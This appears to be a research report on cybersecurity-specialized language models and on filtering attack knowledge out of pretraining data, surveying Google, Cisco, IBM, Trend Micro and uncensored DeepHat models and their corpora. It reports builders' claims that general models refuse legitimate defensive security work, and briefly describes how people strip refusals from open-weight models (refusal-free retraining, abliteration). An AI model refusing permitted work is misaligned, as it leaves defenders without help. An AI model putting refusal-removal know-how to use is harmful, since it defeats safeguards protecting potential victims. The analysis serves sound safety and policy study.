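# Security-specialized language models and the filtering of attack knowledge

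## What are security-specialized models, and what does filtering remove?

A security-specialized model is a language model with extra training on cybersecurity material, such as descriptions of software flaws, reports on past break-ins and worked solutions to hacking exercises. Google and Cisco build such models, as do smaller groups that publish theirs for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weak points. Other developers instead try to remove text about computer attacks from the data for their general-purpose models before training starts, which is called pretraining data filtering.

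Adding and deleting both work through the same channel, the text that a model reads while it trains.

### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model reads text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, and learns by repeatedly predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In the next stage, pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. When the model predicts wrongly, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

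Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that large-scale pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly draws those capabilities out into a usable form. They give the example of GPT-2, which Radford and others trained in 2019 on English documents. Only a few of the documents contained a French phrase or sentence, but the model could still produce basic French. Models presumably learn attack techniques in the same way, and need not have read a hacking manual if enough fragments of one are scattered through forum posts, bug reports and news stories.

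Developers then adapt the base model in several ways. Continued pretraining resumes next-word prediction on a large body of text from one field, so it can add facts and vocabulary in bulk. Mid-training uses a smaller, curated and often synthetic corpus, and comes before the model learns to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions with good answers, or on records of completed work, such as how an analyst traced an alarm to its cause. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards the successful attempts. Capture-the-flag exercises, which are staged hacking puzzles whose solver must retrieve a hidden string, suit this method because a program can check the string without a human judge.

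*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) counts continued pretraining as a kind of fine-tuning. This report treats them separately because a corpus of millions of pages can cover a field much more fully than a few thousand example answers. Distillation is a shortcut in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A developer without a good collection of security text can use it to get some of that material from another company's model.

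### How filtering works

If most knowledge enters during pretraining, a developer who wants a model without some of that knowledge can remove the documents that contain it. This is difficult because a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They state that the method carries over to other subjects.

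In the first stage, a program searches each document for about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted subject. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a relevance classifier, which is a small model trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents, decides whether each remaining document belongs to the subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing that the language model needed.

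For the main part of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. They preferred losing harmless text to letting unwanted text through, and the resulting models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as their test subject, marked individual tokens within a document, then either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank placeholder. The rest of the document stayed in use.

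A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), summarizing the field in *DETER*, report that further training undoes unlearning quickly, while filtering withstands it for longer.

### What an open-weight release allows

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it, retrain it and share the altered version. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it or see what people ask it. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page. This deters casual users but does not affect copies people have already saved.

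Open release matters for security models primarily because it makes them cheaper to build. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a team that starts from an open base model pays only for the adaptation, which a small company or one determined person can afford.

Filtering also matters because users can remove a model's refusals, its trained habit of declining certain requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed such safeguards. Other users had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, so a model often stays available after its first publisher has gone. The figures are approximate because they count pages on the site, some of which may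 hold the same weights, and a language model sorted them. They still show that removing refusals has become routine.

### Knowledge, skill and willingness

Discussions of what a model "can do" with computer attacks often conflate what it knows, what it can accomplish with tools, and what it will answer. This report calls the last of these "willingness", meaning a trained pattern of response, with no implication about motives.

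*CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on 430 software vulnerabilities in three steps each. Its worked example is a known flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. One of PHP's functions for reading compressed files handles errors badly, so a program can write data outside the memory reserved for it. The first step tests knowledge by asking the model to explain the flaw, its cause and the part of PHP it affects. The second asks for a proof of concept, the smallest input that makes PHP crash and so proves that the flaw is real. The third asks for an exploit, code that an attacker could use to take advantage of the flaw.

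The later steps depend less on recall and more on writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. A language model can do this when developers surround it with scaffolding, software that gives it a command line, a browser or a memory and lets it act over many rounds. Part of the skill is ordinary programming, which a filter aimed at descriptions of attacks does not remove. Labels also do little to help separate the steps. Public code collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so filtering by those words would delete some harmless demonstrations and keep some working attacks.

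A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write it, which is why people remove refusals. 10a Labs describes the usual methods. Some people retrain the model on conversations from which they have deleted every refusal. Others find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusing and suppress it, a technique known as abliteration. Neither method has to teach the model anything about computers, because the model already has that knowledge.

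Filtering acts on knowledge, and with it the weakness moves elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the O'Brien study by the research group that led it, contains a plain illustration: a model that does not know how to make a bomb is little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. But a model can also use what someone puts in front of it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave them to their filtered models twice. Without the abstracts the models did little better than guess. With the right abstract in the prompt, they came close to the unfiltered model. A search tool supplies the same kind of help, provided that it finds the right page. (O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search tool could often have found the page unaided, which limits how much the model contributes.)

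O'Brien and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they say fits the results so far, about why filtering works better on knowledge than on a general willingness to go along with harmful requests. Precise facts come from a small subset of documents, which a developer can remove, but that willingness doesn't depend on precise facts. Other researchers who filtered toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate.

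### One document, two kinds of reader

These filtering experiments dealt with biology and medicine, where dangerous papers are fairly easy to tell from ordinary ones. In security, the two are harder to separate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a related technique that puts a warning marker before hazardous sentences instead of removing them from the training text. For biology, general encyclopedia articles provided enough harmless material to preserve the model's normal abilities. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the security field, compared with only 849 documents containing markers. Without them, a model tends to refuse harmless security requests along with hazardous ones, because the knowledge involved is so similar.

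MITRE, an American non-profit organization, maintains ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, the security field's term for how they operate. Version 20 of October 2026 lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company computer systems, alongside 703 strategies for detecting them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). One technique is credential dumping, in which an intruder who already controls a computer copies the passwords, or scrambled versions of them, that the operating system keeps in its memory or files, then uses them to log in to other machines on the network.

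MITRE's entry *OS Credential Dumping* (2017) briefly describes the technique and lists 20 hacker groups and malicious programs that have used it, with the tools they chose. It also gives nine protective measures and advice on detecting the theft on Windows, Linux and macOS. MITRE notes that both attackers and professional testers use several of the tools. A sub-entry on one part of Windows memory, MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), adds example commands.

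Analysts in a security operations centre, the department that watches an organization's systems for intruders, read such pages. They sort through alarms, many of which come from detection rules. A rule is a query that searches records of computer activity for signs of a particular technique. The Western Australian government's centre publishes a rule for this sub-entry, titled with its MITRE number, *T1003.001*. The rule's page repeats one of MITRE's example commands because analysts have to know what the theft looks like in the records. A novice intruder could copy the command from the same page.

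Dropping the whole document would deprive the analyst of the protective measures and detection advice. A finer filter could hide only the commands, but the remaining text would still reveal something about the attack. MITRE's detection advice for Windows is to look for an unusual program that opens the memory where the passwords are and then copies it or writes a file, and this sequence outlines the attack.

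### Remove, leave or add

A developer who comes across this page while assembling training data has three options. The first is to remove it, along with thousands like it, and accept a model that is worse at explaining the technique to defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could partly remedy this by filtering the training data and letting trusted customers connect the model to a database of the missing material. Developers of open-weight models can't control access in this way.

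A developer may also keep security pages as they appear online, so that security text makes up about the same share of the training data as it does of the web. Safety then depends on the model's refusals and, if the model runs on the developer's own servers, on monitoring what users ask.

A developer can also add security knowledge by upweighting security text, which means giving it a larger share of training than it has in ordinary web data. The thorough way to do this is continued pretraining on a security corpus. The motive is usually defensive. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe security operations centres with more alarms than their staff can read, and cite industry estimates of between 1.8 and 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide. They think language models could take over part of that work, but that general models lack specialized knowledge, among other things.

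Developers can also combine these options, for instance by deleting finished exploits while adding guidance on defence. But each developer's decision covers only its own model. MITRE's page remains online, where anyone with a base model can use it as training text, and the maker of a security-specialized model may already have done so and published the weights. This raises the question of what removal achieves if other developers add the same material.

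## Who builds these models, and who may use them?

Developers who add security text to their models' training data differ mainly in whom they allow to use the models. Google runs its security models on its own servers and chooses who can use them. Cisco, Trend Micro, IBM and several research groups publish weights that anyone can download. A few smaller developers have published weights for models they trained to answer requests that other models refuse.

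### Google's security models

Google announced Sec-PaLM on 24 April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a security industry event. The model is named after PaLM, Google's general-purpose model at the time. In *Supercharging security with generative AI*, Potti (2023) explained that Google had fine-tuned it with its own threat intelligence (information about attackers and their current methods) and that of Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins and that Google bought in 2022. Mandiant's material covers software flaws, malicious programs, the traces intruders leave and profiles of how particular groups behave. Potti makes a broader claim in SiliconANGLE's *Google takes an opinionated view of how generative AI can be used* (2023), saying that Google trained the model on "all of the Mandiant threat intel data" as well as its own.

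A 2025 version of Google Cloud's product documentation, *Gemini in Google SecOps*, lists the training data more fully, including security blogs, threat reports, detection rules, procedures for responding to alarms, and malware scripts. Google therefore trained a product for defenders partly on attack code, which a filter for attack knowledge would aim to remove.

Customers used Sec-PaLM through Google's products and did not receive the weights. Access began with a preview of Code Insight, a feature of Google's file-checking service VirusTotal that explains what a suspicious script does. Potti promised more features for trusted testers in the following months and wider previews that summer. Customers could also connect their own private data, which the model would read only when it answered a question.

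Google later made Sec-PaLM part of SecLM, a platform that *Product Vision for AI-Powered Security* (Shankar and Hay, 2024) describes as a combination of several models, fixed program logic and searches. When a user asks whether a file is malicious, SecLM can search Google's threat databases and add the findings to the prompt. A model then writes a reply that may name the group behind the file. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

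Whether a model is trained on attack knowledge or looks it up matters for filtering. Anyone who holds a model's weights also holds the knowledge trained into it, whereas a database stays with its owner, who can correct it overnight or close it to a particular user. If Google built SecLM on a filtered model, the service would be one form of the arrangement that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for trusted customers. Google Cloud's current documentation, *Gemini in Google SecOps overview*, no longer names Sec-PaLM. It lists much the same material, including malware scripts, as data that SecLM "uses", which could mean either training or looking up.

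Google introduced Sec-Gemini v1, which relies heavily on looking up information, on 4 April 2025. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) describes it as Google's Gemini model combined with security tools and nearly current data, including data from Mandiant and from OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software. In the announcement's example, a user asks about the hacking group Salt Typhoon, and the model describes it using Mandiant's data. When the user then asks about the software flaws in that description, the model takes the details from OSV and uses Mandiant's data to link the flaws to particular attackers.

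It is less clear whether Google also gave Sec-Gemini extra security training. The announcement mentions none, but in CyberScoop's *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases*, one of Sec-Gemini's developers describes constantly training it on "very precise data" from Google's threat intelligence. The developer also said its answers can reflect a patch released in the past few days. That would be hard to achieve by training alone, so looking up information probably accounts for most of the difference between Sec-Gemini and ordinary Gemini.

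Google offered Sec-Gemini free, for research only, to organizations and professionals it selected from those who applied. It planned to admit dozens in the first group. In *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products* (2025), a Google employee who posts as DrScott calls Sec-Gemini a research project whose best ideas, including improvements in retrieval, Google moves into SecLM. *EP259 Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM* (2026), an episode of Google's Cloud Security Podcast, still presented Sec-Gemini as a current project in January 2026.

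Google's next security model has more of its specialization in the weights. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google fine-tuned 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller and cheaper models, to find software flaws, confirm them and write the repairs. It says Google can teach its models to operate professional tools, read millions of lines of code and work on one problem for hours by using records such as OSV's more than 700,000 entries and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs until they fail. Sec-PaLM helped analysts understand reports about attacks, whereas Flash Cyber does much of the work of a human who looks for software flaws, a skill that attackers also need.

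Popa and Flynn give this dual use as the reason for restricting access. Google announced the model on 21 July 2026 for governments and trusted partners only, who were to use it through CodeMender, Google's program for finding and repairing flaws. Other customers can run CodeMender's basic functions with ordinary Gemini models. The Fairwind Program followed in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access to Google's cyber defence tools for governments and trusted partners. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that some members now get a leading general-purpose model with its security restrictions lifted. OpenAI also uses an access programme for the security-trained model it announced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

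### Open models from companies and universities

Outside Google, researchers began with small models for analysing security text, such as CyBERT, SecureBERT and CTI-BERT. *RedSage* (2026) describes these as built for single tasks, with unpublished data. The open models of 2025 and 2026 are larger, and most are conversational.

Cisco, the network equipment company, bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence and built a team named Foundation AI around it. Cisco's *Foundation AI* blog dates the team's first model, Foundation-Sec-8B, to 28 April 2025. The team started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, and continued its pretraining on security text. Cisco described this text as publicly available, and *RedSage* gives its size as 5.1 billion tokens. Cisco has published the weights. It announced in 2025 that it planned to open-source the training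 pipeline, but as of January 2026 it had not released the corpus.

Foundation-Sec-8B was a base model, and a version that follows instructions came out in August 2025. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose not to teach the new version more security facts because earlier research suggested that doing so makes a model more likely to invent things. The base model, released in April, therefore already contained nearly all of the instruct version's security knowledge. Cisco had not yet trained the base model on human preferences, the stage at which developers usually teach refusals.

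A third version, which reasons through a problem before answering, followed on 28 January 2026, nine months after Cisco first announced it. In the Hugging Face model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, Cisco recommends running the model on an organization's own computers. Most of the intended uses it lists are defensive, such as sorting alarms and summarizing incidents, but they also include writing attack plans for red teams, the staff or contractors who imitate attackers to test an organization. The uses Cisco rules out include malware, phishing messages and attack plans against specific organizations.

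A red team's plan may be nearly identical to a criminal's, except that the red team's target has agreed to the attack. Cisco acknowledges in the model card that the model cannot verify who its users are or what they intend. Cisco trained the model to decline harmful requests, and the reasoning version scored 93% on HarmBench, a standard test of this, compared with 62.75% for Meta's instruction-following Llama of the same size. But Cisco does not guarantee safe behaviour and advises users to add a separate filter for malicious requests, which people who download the weights can choose not to do. Cisco also uses the family commercially, and in December 2025 it put an updated version into a product that detects suspicious logins.

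Trend Micro, a security software company, released its Primus models in 2025. According to *RedSage*, Primus comes with 2.75 billion tokens of text for continued pretraining and 835 examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that Primus started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an unusual choice for continued pretraining. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models as starting points for their own fine-tuning and found that base models learned better.

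Levi and colleagues at IBM built the CyberPal 2.0 family of models. They did no continued pretraining, but fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on security questions with worked answers, which they developed from an earlier collection of 403,000 examples. IBM released the largest model, the tests and the code for preparing the data. Levi and colleagues present CyberPal as a defensive model, but they write that it needs a thorough understanding of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, their tools and their probable routes into a network.

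*RedSage*, from January 2026, is more open than any of these because its makers publish the data and code along with the model. *MiST*, from September 2026, uses mid-training on a small collection of expert-checked texts and a larger body of synthetic material generated from it.

Published data may matter more for filtering than published weights. A downloaded model becomes outdated, as Llama 3.1, from 2024, will. But anyone with enough computing power can train a newer, stronger base model on a published corpus, even if that model's developer had filtered out text about attacks. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* points out that restricted models like OpenAI's add nothing to the publicly available data, however capable they are.

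### Uncensored models for penetration testers

WhiteRabbitNeo is a series of open-weight models for penetration testers. Its main sponsor, Kindo, sells software for running AI models in technical work. The makers trained earlier versions on 100,000 samples of security data. For version 2.5, in late 2024, they started from Alibaba's Qwen models and used 1.7 million samples of offensive and defensive material. In SecurityWeek's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, Kindo's Andy Manoske names MITRE's vulnerability databases and public threat intelligence feeds among the training sources. The model also trained on administrators' everyday work, such as writing firewall rules and managing access to cloud services, and it can look up newly reported flaws.

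Manoske argues that WhiteRabbitNeo must be uncensored because it tests a company's weak points by writing exploits for them, and concedes that attackers can use it in the same way. Manoske compares it with Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits that drew a lot of hostility when it first appeared. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could write their own exploits at least as fast as Metasploit's contributors, so Metasploit mainly helped professional testers.

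The comparison with Metasploit holds only in part, because defenders can study Metasploit's exploits one by one and learn to recognize them, whereas a model writes new code on request. Manoske replies that the makers try to keep WhiteRabbitNeo's exploits easy for security software to recognize and hard to disguise, because honest testers do not need disguise. That may be true of the model as Kindo ships it, but someone who has the weights can retrain it or disguise the code with another tool. Two of the outside experts SecurityWeek asked welcomed the model but urged caution. Amit Zimerman of Oasis Security wanted strict rules for organizations that use it, and Mayuresh Dani of Qualys wanted people to check everything it produces.

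Kindo has since renamed the series DeepHat. Hugging Face's *DeepHat* page lists one public model, DeepHat V1 7B, last updated in August 2025, and no datasets. According to a copy of the model card that another user uploaded, Hugging Face's *DeepHat V1 7B*, the licence combines Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, change and redistribute a work, with a list of forbidden uses.

Under this list, users may not break any law with the model, exploit minors, spread harmful falsehoods, generate personal information without authorization or discriminate against people. They may not put it to military use "in any way", which on a plain reading bars even an army from using it to test its own network. The list does not mention malware or unauthorized break-ins, so these fall under the general ban on illegal use. Users also accept sole responsibility for what they do and agree to compensate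 the makers for any resulting claims and legal fees.

Such terms give the makers some legal protection and may influence companies that have lawyers. They are unlikely to deter someone who already intends to commit a crime. Control of a model can also pass quickly to others, as with the uploaded copy, which is now available from an account that Kindo does not run.

Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* page describes the current version as a proprietary model with 30 billion weights that runs inside Kindo's own software, on the customer's premises if necessary. Kindo still advertises it as uncensored and lists real attack methods and "dark web signals" among its training material. The original open project remains available, so only the newer model is restricted.

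Lily, from SegoLily Labs, is a smaller effort. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that the lab fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on 22,000 hand-written conversations about security and hacking. Levi and colleagues note that practitioners often release models like DeepHat and Lily without a technical report or a description of the training data, which makes the models hard to compare or reproduce.

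The table sets out what the makers of the main families have published.

| Model | Maker | Starting model | Weights | Added training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-PaLM (2023) | Google | PaLM | Closed | Closed |
| Sec-Gemini v1 (2025) | Google | Gemini | Closed | Closed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (2026) | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | Closed |
| Foundation-Sec-8B and later versions (2025–2026) | Cisco | Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Closed |
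| Primus (2025) | Trend Micro | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Open | Open |
| CyberPal 2.0 (2026) | IBM | Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b | Largest model open | Preparation code open |
| DeepHat V1 7B (2025) | Kindo | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Open, with forbidden uses | No public datasets |
| DeepHat v2 | Kindo | Not named | Closed | Closed |

### The builders' reasons

Most of the published arguments for these models come from companies that sell security products or AI services. They mainly complain that commercial general-purpose models refuse legitimate work. Manoske told SecurityWeek that a company using such a model "can't ask security questions" about its own infrastructure. Kindo claims, without giving a figure, that censored models refuse "large portions" of offensive and investigative work. Weerawardhena and colleagues, at Cisco, also write that strict safety guardrails limit the usefulness of commercial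 models in security. Levi and colleagues, at IBM, repeat the point, citing the Cisco report.

Popa and Flynn offer more concrete evidence. They compared models on finding flaws in code changes to Google's Chrome browser, and left out competitors' models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because these refused the task. Google has an interest in this comparison too, but finding flaws in one's own browser is plainly defensive work, so the complaint about refusals has some basis. A developer can address it without publishing an uncensored model by lifting the restrictions for approved users, as Google now does, though this leaves out testers whom no company has approved.

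Another reason is that organizations often cannot share their security data. Logs and incident records contain private and sensitive information, and Levi and colleagues write that many companies must keep them on their own premises to meet legal requirements. Cisco likewise says that many security organizations are not allowed to send data to outside services at all. Google's promise not to store SecLM customers' prompts or train on them would not satisfy such a rule. These restrictions favour models that customers can run themselves, although a vendor can supply one without releasing its weights publicly, as with DeepHat v2.

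Builders also point to a shortage of good security data. Cisco explains that real incidents are infrequent, victims often keep them secret, and even experts find them hard to label. To measure part of the shortage, Weerawardhena and colleagues searched eight public collections of the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. They estimated that between 0.2% and 1.8% of the requests in each concerned cybersecurity. The estimate covers only that late stage of training, not the amount of security text in the pretraining data of general-purpose models. *MiST* and *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* also stress the shortage, and each offers its own data as a remedy.

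Cost also matters, because a security department may want a model to read every alarm and every code change. Levi and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer small models. Popa and Flynn defend the choice of Flash similarly, since CodeMender can call a cheap model many times on the same code.

Only some of these reasons support open weights. Cisco's case for publishing them rests more on independence. A team that holds the weights can retrain the model for its own tasks, replace it when something better appears, and keep using it without worrying that a supplier will withdraw it. Cisco adds that shared work accumulates across the industry. Attackers who download the weights also gain this independence.

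## How is security text added, and how much of it describes attacks?

Only a small part of the web deals with computer security, so a developer who wants billions of tokens on the subject has to search for them. Three teams have described in detail how they obtained such text. Cisco ran its own crawl of the web for Foundation-Sec-8B, the RedSage team searched an existing collection of web pages, and the company Dream had a language model rewrite a small expert library for MiST. These methods are relevant to filtering because finding security text to add is nearly the same task as finding it to delete.

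### Foundation-Sec-8B: a new crawl

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco collected its text. A crawler started from a list of security websites and saved each page it visited. It followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check, which kept it on topic. The team also wrote separate programs for valuable sources that an ordinary crawler handles badly. The crawl alone gathered more than 4 TiB (about 4.4 trillion bytes) of raw files.

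The team converted the files to plain text and kept every document that contained at least one of about 800 security terms and acronyms. This filter missed few relevant documents but let in many irrelevant ones, since a page can contain a security term without being about security.

The team therefore also trained a small classifier, using 13,000 security-related and 13,000 unrelated documents labelled by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924 on documents held back for testing. F1 combines precision, the share of selected documents that are about security, with recall, the share of security documents that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

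Cisco also tried the usual filters for low-quality text. It drew 1,000 documents at random from the crawl, had a leading language model judge the quality and relevance of each, and compared the filters' choices with those judgements. Some filters removed pages from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and from CVE, the public numbered list of known software flaws. The team dropped most of these filters.

In the last steps the team removed repeated paragraphs and personal information, then upsampled good texts on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures so that the model would see them more often than they occurred in the crawl. Kassianik and colleagues do not say how much more often. Just under 25 GiB remained, about 0.6% of the raw files by size, though part of that reduction came from removing menus, page code and other clutter. The remaining text contained 5.1 billion tokens. The team continued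 pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 99% of them and kept the rest for testing.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a different total of 8 billion tokens for the same base model and does not explain the difference. To train the reasoning version, Cisco then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about two million worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. Over a quarter concerned security, mostly questions about known flaws, types of weakness and ATT&CK techniques. Mathematics and programming made up about a third, and the rest covered general instructions, conversation, science and safety.

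### RedSage and Primus: searching a public collection

RedSage started with FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned English web pages that Hugging Face built from the Common Crawl web archive. It used all of FineWeb's crawls from 2013 to the end of 2024, about 15 trillion tokens.

*RedSage* used a classifier adapted from ModernBERT, a small model that reads and classifies text, to find security pages. The training examples were 4.62 million posts and papers from Reddit, Stack Exchange and the preprint archive arXiv, labeled by forum categories, tags and keywords rather than by a language model. On about 2,460 web articles, the classifier had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 90.2%. It then selected about 125 million documents from FineWeb, containing 89.8 billion tokens.

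A model trained for a long time on only security text tends to lose other abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, the team added general educational text equal to 30% of the security text, then removed near-duplicates from the mixture. The team sorted the remaining 46.8 billion tokens by date and divided them into 20 parts. To save computing, it trained on only the five most recent, about 11.7 billion tokens. If deduplication removed both kinds of text at the same rate, roughly 9 billion of these tokens came from security pages.

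After the web text, the model read two smaller collections that the team had chosen by source:

- RedSage-Seed, with 28,637 documents and 149.8 million tokens, comes from encyclopedia articles, MITRE's and other frameworks, hacking tutorials and manuals for command-line tools.
- RedSage-Dump, with about 700 million tokens, is broader. Nearly half of it comes from computer education sites, and more than a quarter consists of the technical documents that define internet protocols. Vulnerability records, news and US government guidance make up much of the rest.

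*RedSage* turned RedSage-Seed into 266,180 synthetic conversations for supervised fine-tuning. One language model read a piece of source text and suggested skills to teach from it and ways to present them. A second model then wrote the conversations. In the paper's example, the source is the manual page for arp-scan, a program that lists the machines on a local network. The first model's suggestions included a simulated scan and a troubleshooting session, and the second model wrote a tutorial in which a user asks how to read the results.

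Trend Micro had searched FineWeb earlier, with a different classifier, for *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). The team first collected 190.9 million tokens from chosen sources as examples of security text, then took ten times as many random documents from FineWeb for contrast. The classifier trained on both sets gave every FineWeb document a score between 0 and 1.

Yu and colleagues sampled 50 documents from each band of scores and asked GPT-4o whether they concerned security. More than 60% did in the higher bands, but the share fell under half below a score of 0.003, so they set the cutoff there. The text above the cutoff came to 15.3 billion tokens. Five-sixths of it was duplicate text, because FineWeb's makers had removed duplicates only within each crawl. After removing the duplicates, Trend Micro kept 2.57 billion tokens and added the chosen sources.

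The two searches covered roughly the same web pages, yet RedSage's classifier found almost six times as much security text as Trend Micro's. Cybersecurity text has no agreed definition, so neither team can be called wrong. For example, a forum post about a forgotten router password might pass one classifier and fail the other.

### MiST: rewriting a small expert library

According to *MiST*, Dream collected only 64.7 million tokens, about an eightieth of Cisco's corpus, and used them to generate a much larger synthetic corpus. Vulnerability records make up 37% of the collected text. The rest includes security reports, MITRE's catalogues, US government standards, guides to software platforms and Wikipedia articles on security. The smaller items include detection rules and Atomic Red Team, a set of short tests that each imitate one attack technique.

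The team then gave each document to an open-weight Alibaba model with 30 billion weights and had it produce several new texts:

- paraphrases that keep the technical meaning but change the wording and sentence structure;
- lessons in the style of a textbook chapter or a professional blog post;
- short questions and answers, with two further rounds that cover points missed earlier;
- explanations of security labels, such as why a flaw received its severity score.

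The same model graded the texts for factual accuracy, relevance and other qualities, and the team discarded any that scored below 8 out of 10 overall. Dream's researchers acknowledge that, because one model both wrote and checked the texts, it may have overlooked the kinds of error it tends to make. The final mid-training corpus had 975.7 million tokens, 63% of them from lessons. About 4% was general instruction data, included to preserve other abilities.

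Synthetic text thus multiplied the security material more than fourteenfold without adding new facts, except where the rewriting model added some. Dream's researchers chose a fairly small model because the source text was in its prompt, so it did not need to have memorized the facts. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same effect when they put a biology abstract in the prompt. Someone with a modest collection of attack documents therefore does not need a strong security model to turn them into a training corpus.

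Supervised fine-tuning followed mid-training, using 307,679 synthetic security conversations and a far larger amount of general instruction data. Some conversations assign the user a role, such as a student, a programmer or a red team operator reading about a particular flaw. Dream reports better test scores from this recipe than from about 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text.

### The same classifier can remove text

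Cisco used the same two stages as the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, a list of terms followed by a trained classifier. Cisco kept the documents its classifier selected, whereas a filter would remove them. Anyone can also use RedSage's published data and code to build or check a filter for security text.

A missed document matters more when removing text than when adding it, however. If a classifier misses a good document while selecting text to add, the developer loses a little material and can find more, but the model trains on any document the classifier misses during removal. A developer who wants to remove a subject will therefore prefer high recall, even if the filter also discards many harmless pages, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

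Non-security pages are also harder to filter out on the real web than in a test. Cisco trained its classifier on equal numbers of security and non-security documents, but on the web non-security documents outnumber security documents by more than a hundred to one, so even a low false alarm rate lets in many irrelevant pages. In Trend Micro's check, for example, about half of the documents near the cutoff were irrelevant.

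All these classifiers detect a broader category of text than attack knowledge. Cisco's was trained to recognize security text in general, so it accepts both advice on choosing a password and a guide to stealing one. A developer could use it as the first stage of a filter for attack knowledge, but would still need a second classifier to separate attack from defence.

### Security text that other filters remove by accident

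Ordinary data cleaning already removes some security text. FineWeb includes only pages that a language-detection program scored at least 0.65 for English. Kassianik and colleagues point out that such programs often classify security text as "non-English" because it contains code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and they cite this as a reason for building their own corpus.

One example is a vulnerability record for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. It contains one full English sentence, which says that remote attackers could obtain sensitive information through the software's interface for other programs. The rest is version numbers, package names, dates and web addresses. The whole record scores below 0.65.

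Kassianik and colleagues don't say how many records were lost in this way, although many records have a similar form. The loss may be one reason the teams that searched FineWeb also took vulnerability records from other sources. RedSage includes 194,134 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and Primus includes 559,054 vulnerability records.

Another ATT&CK entry, from the same family as the credential-dumping page discussed earlier, describes how intruders on a Linux machine search the memory of running programs for passwords. It includes a search command and advice on detection. Kassianik and colleagues report that this page fails the quality filter of a well-known text-filtering system. C4, an older web collection, excludes any page with a curly bracket, a character common in program code. Yu and colleagues turned that rule off for Primus.

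Such filters judge the form of a page, so they tend to remove terse records and code listings but keep a hacking tutorial written in fluent English. This makes them a poor substitute for a filter designed to remove attack knowledge. Because of them, an "unfiltered" model may still not have been trained on some security text, and part of what the developer of a specialized model adds is text that an earlier cleaning step discarded.

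### Which text counts as describing attacks?

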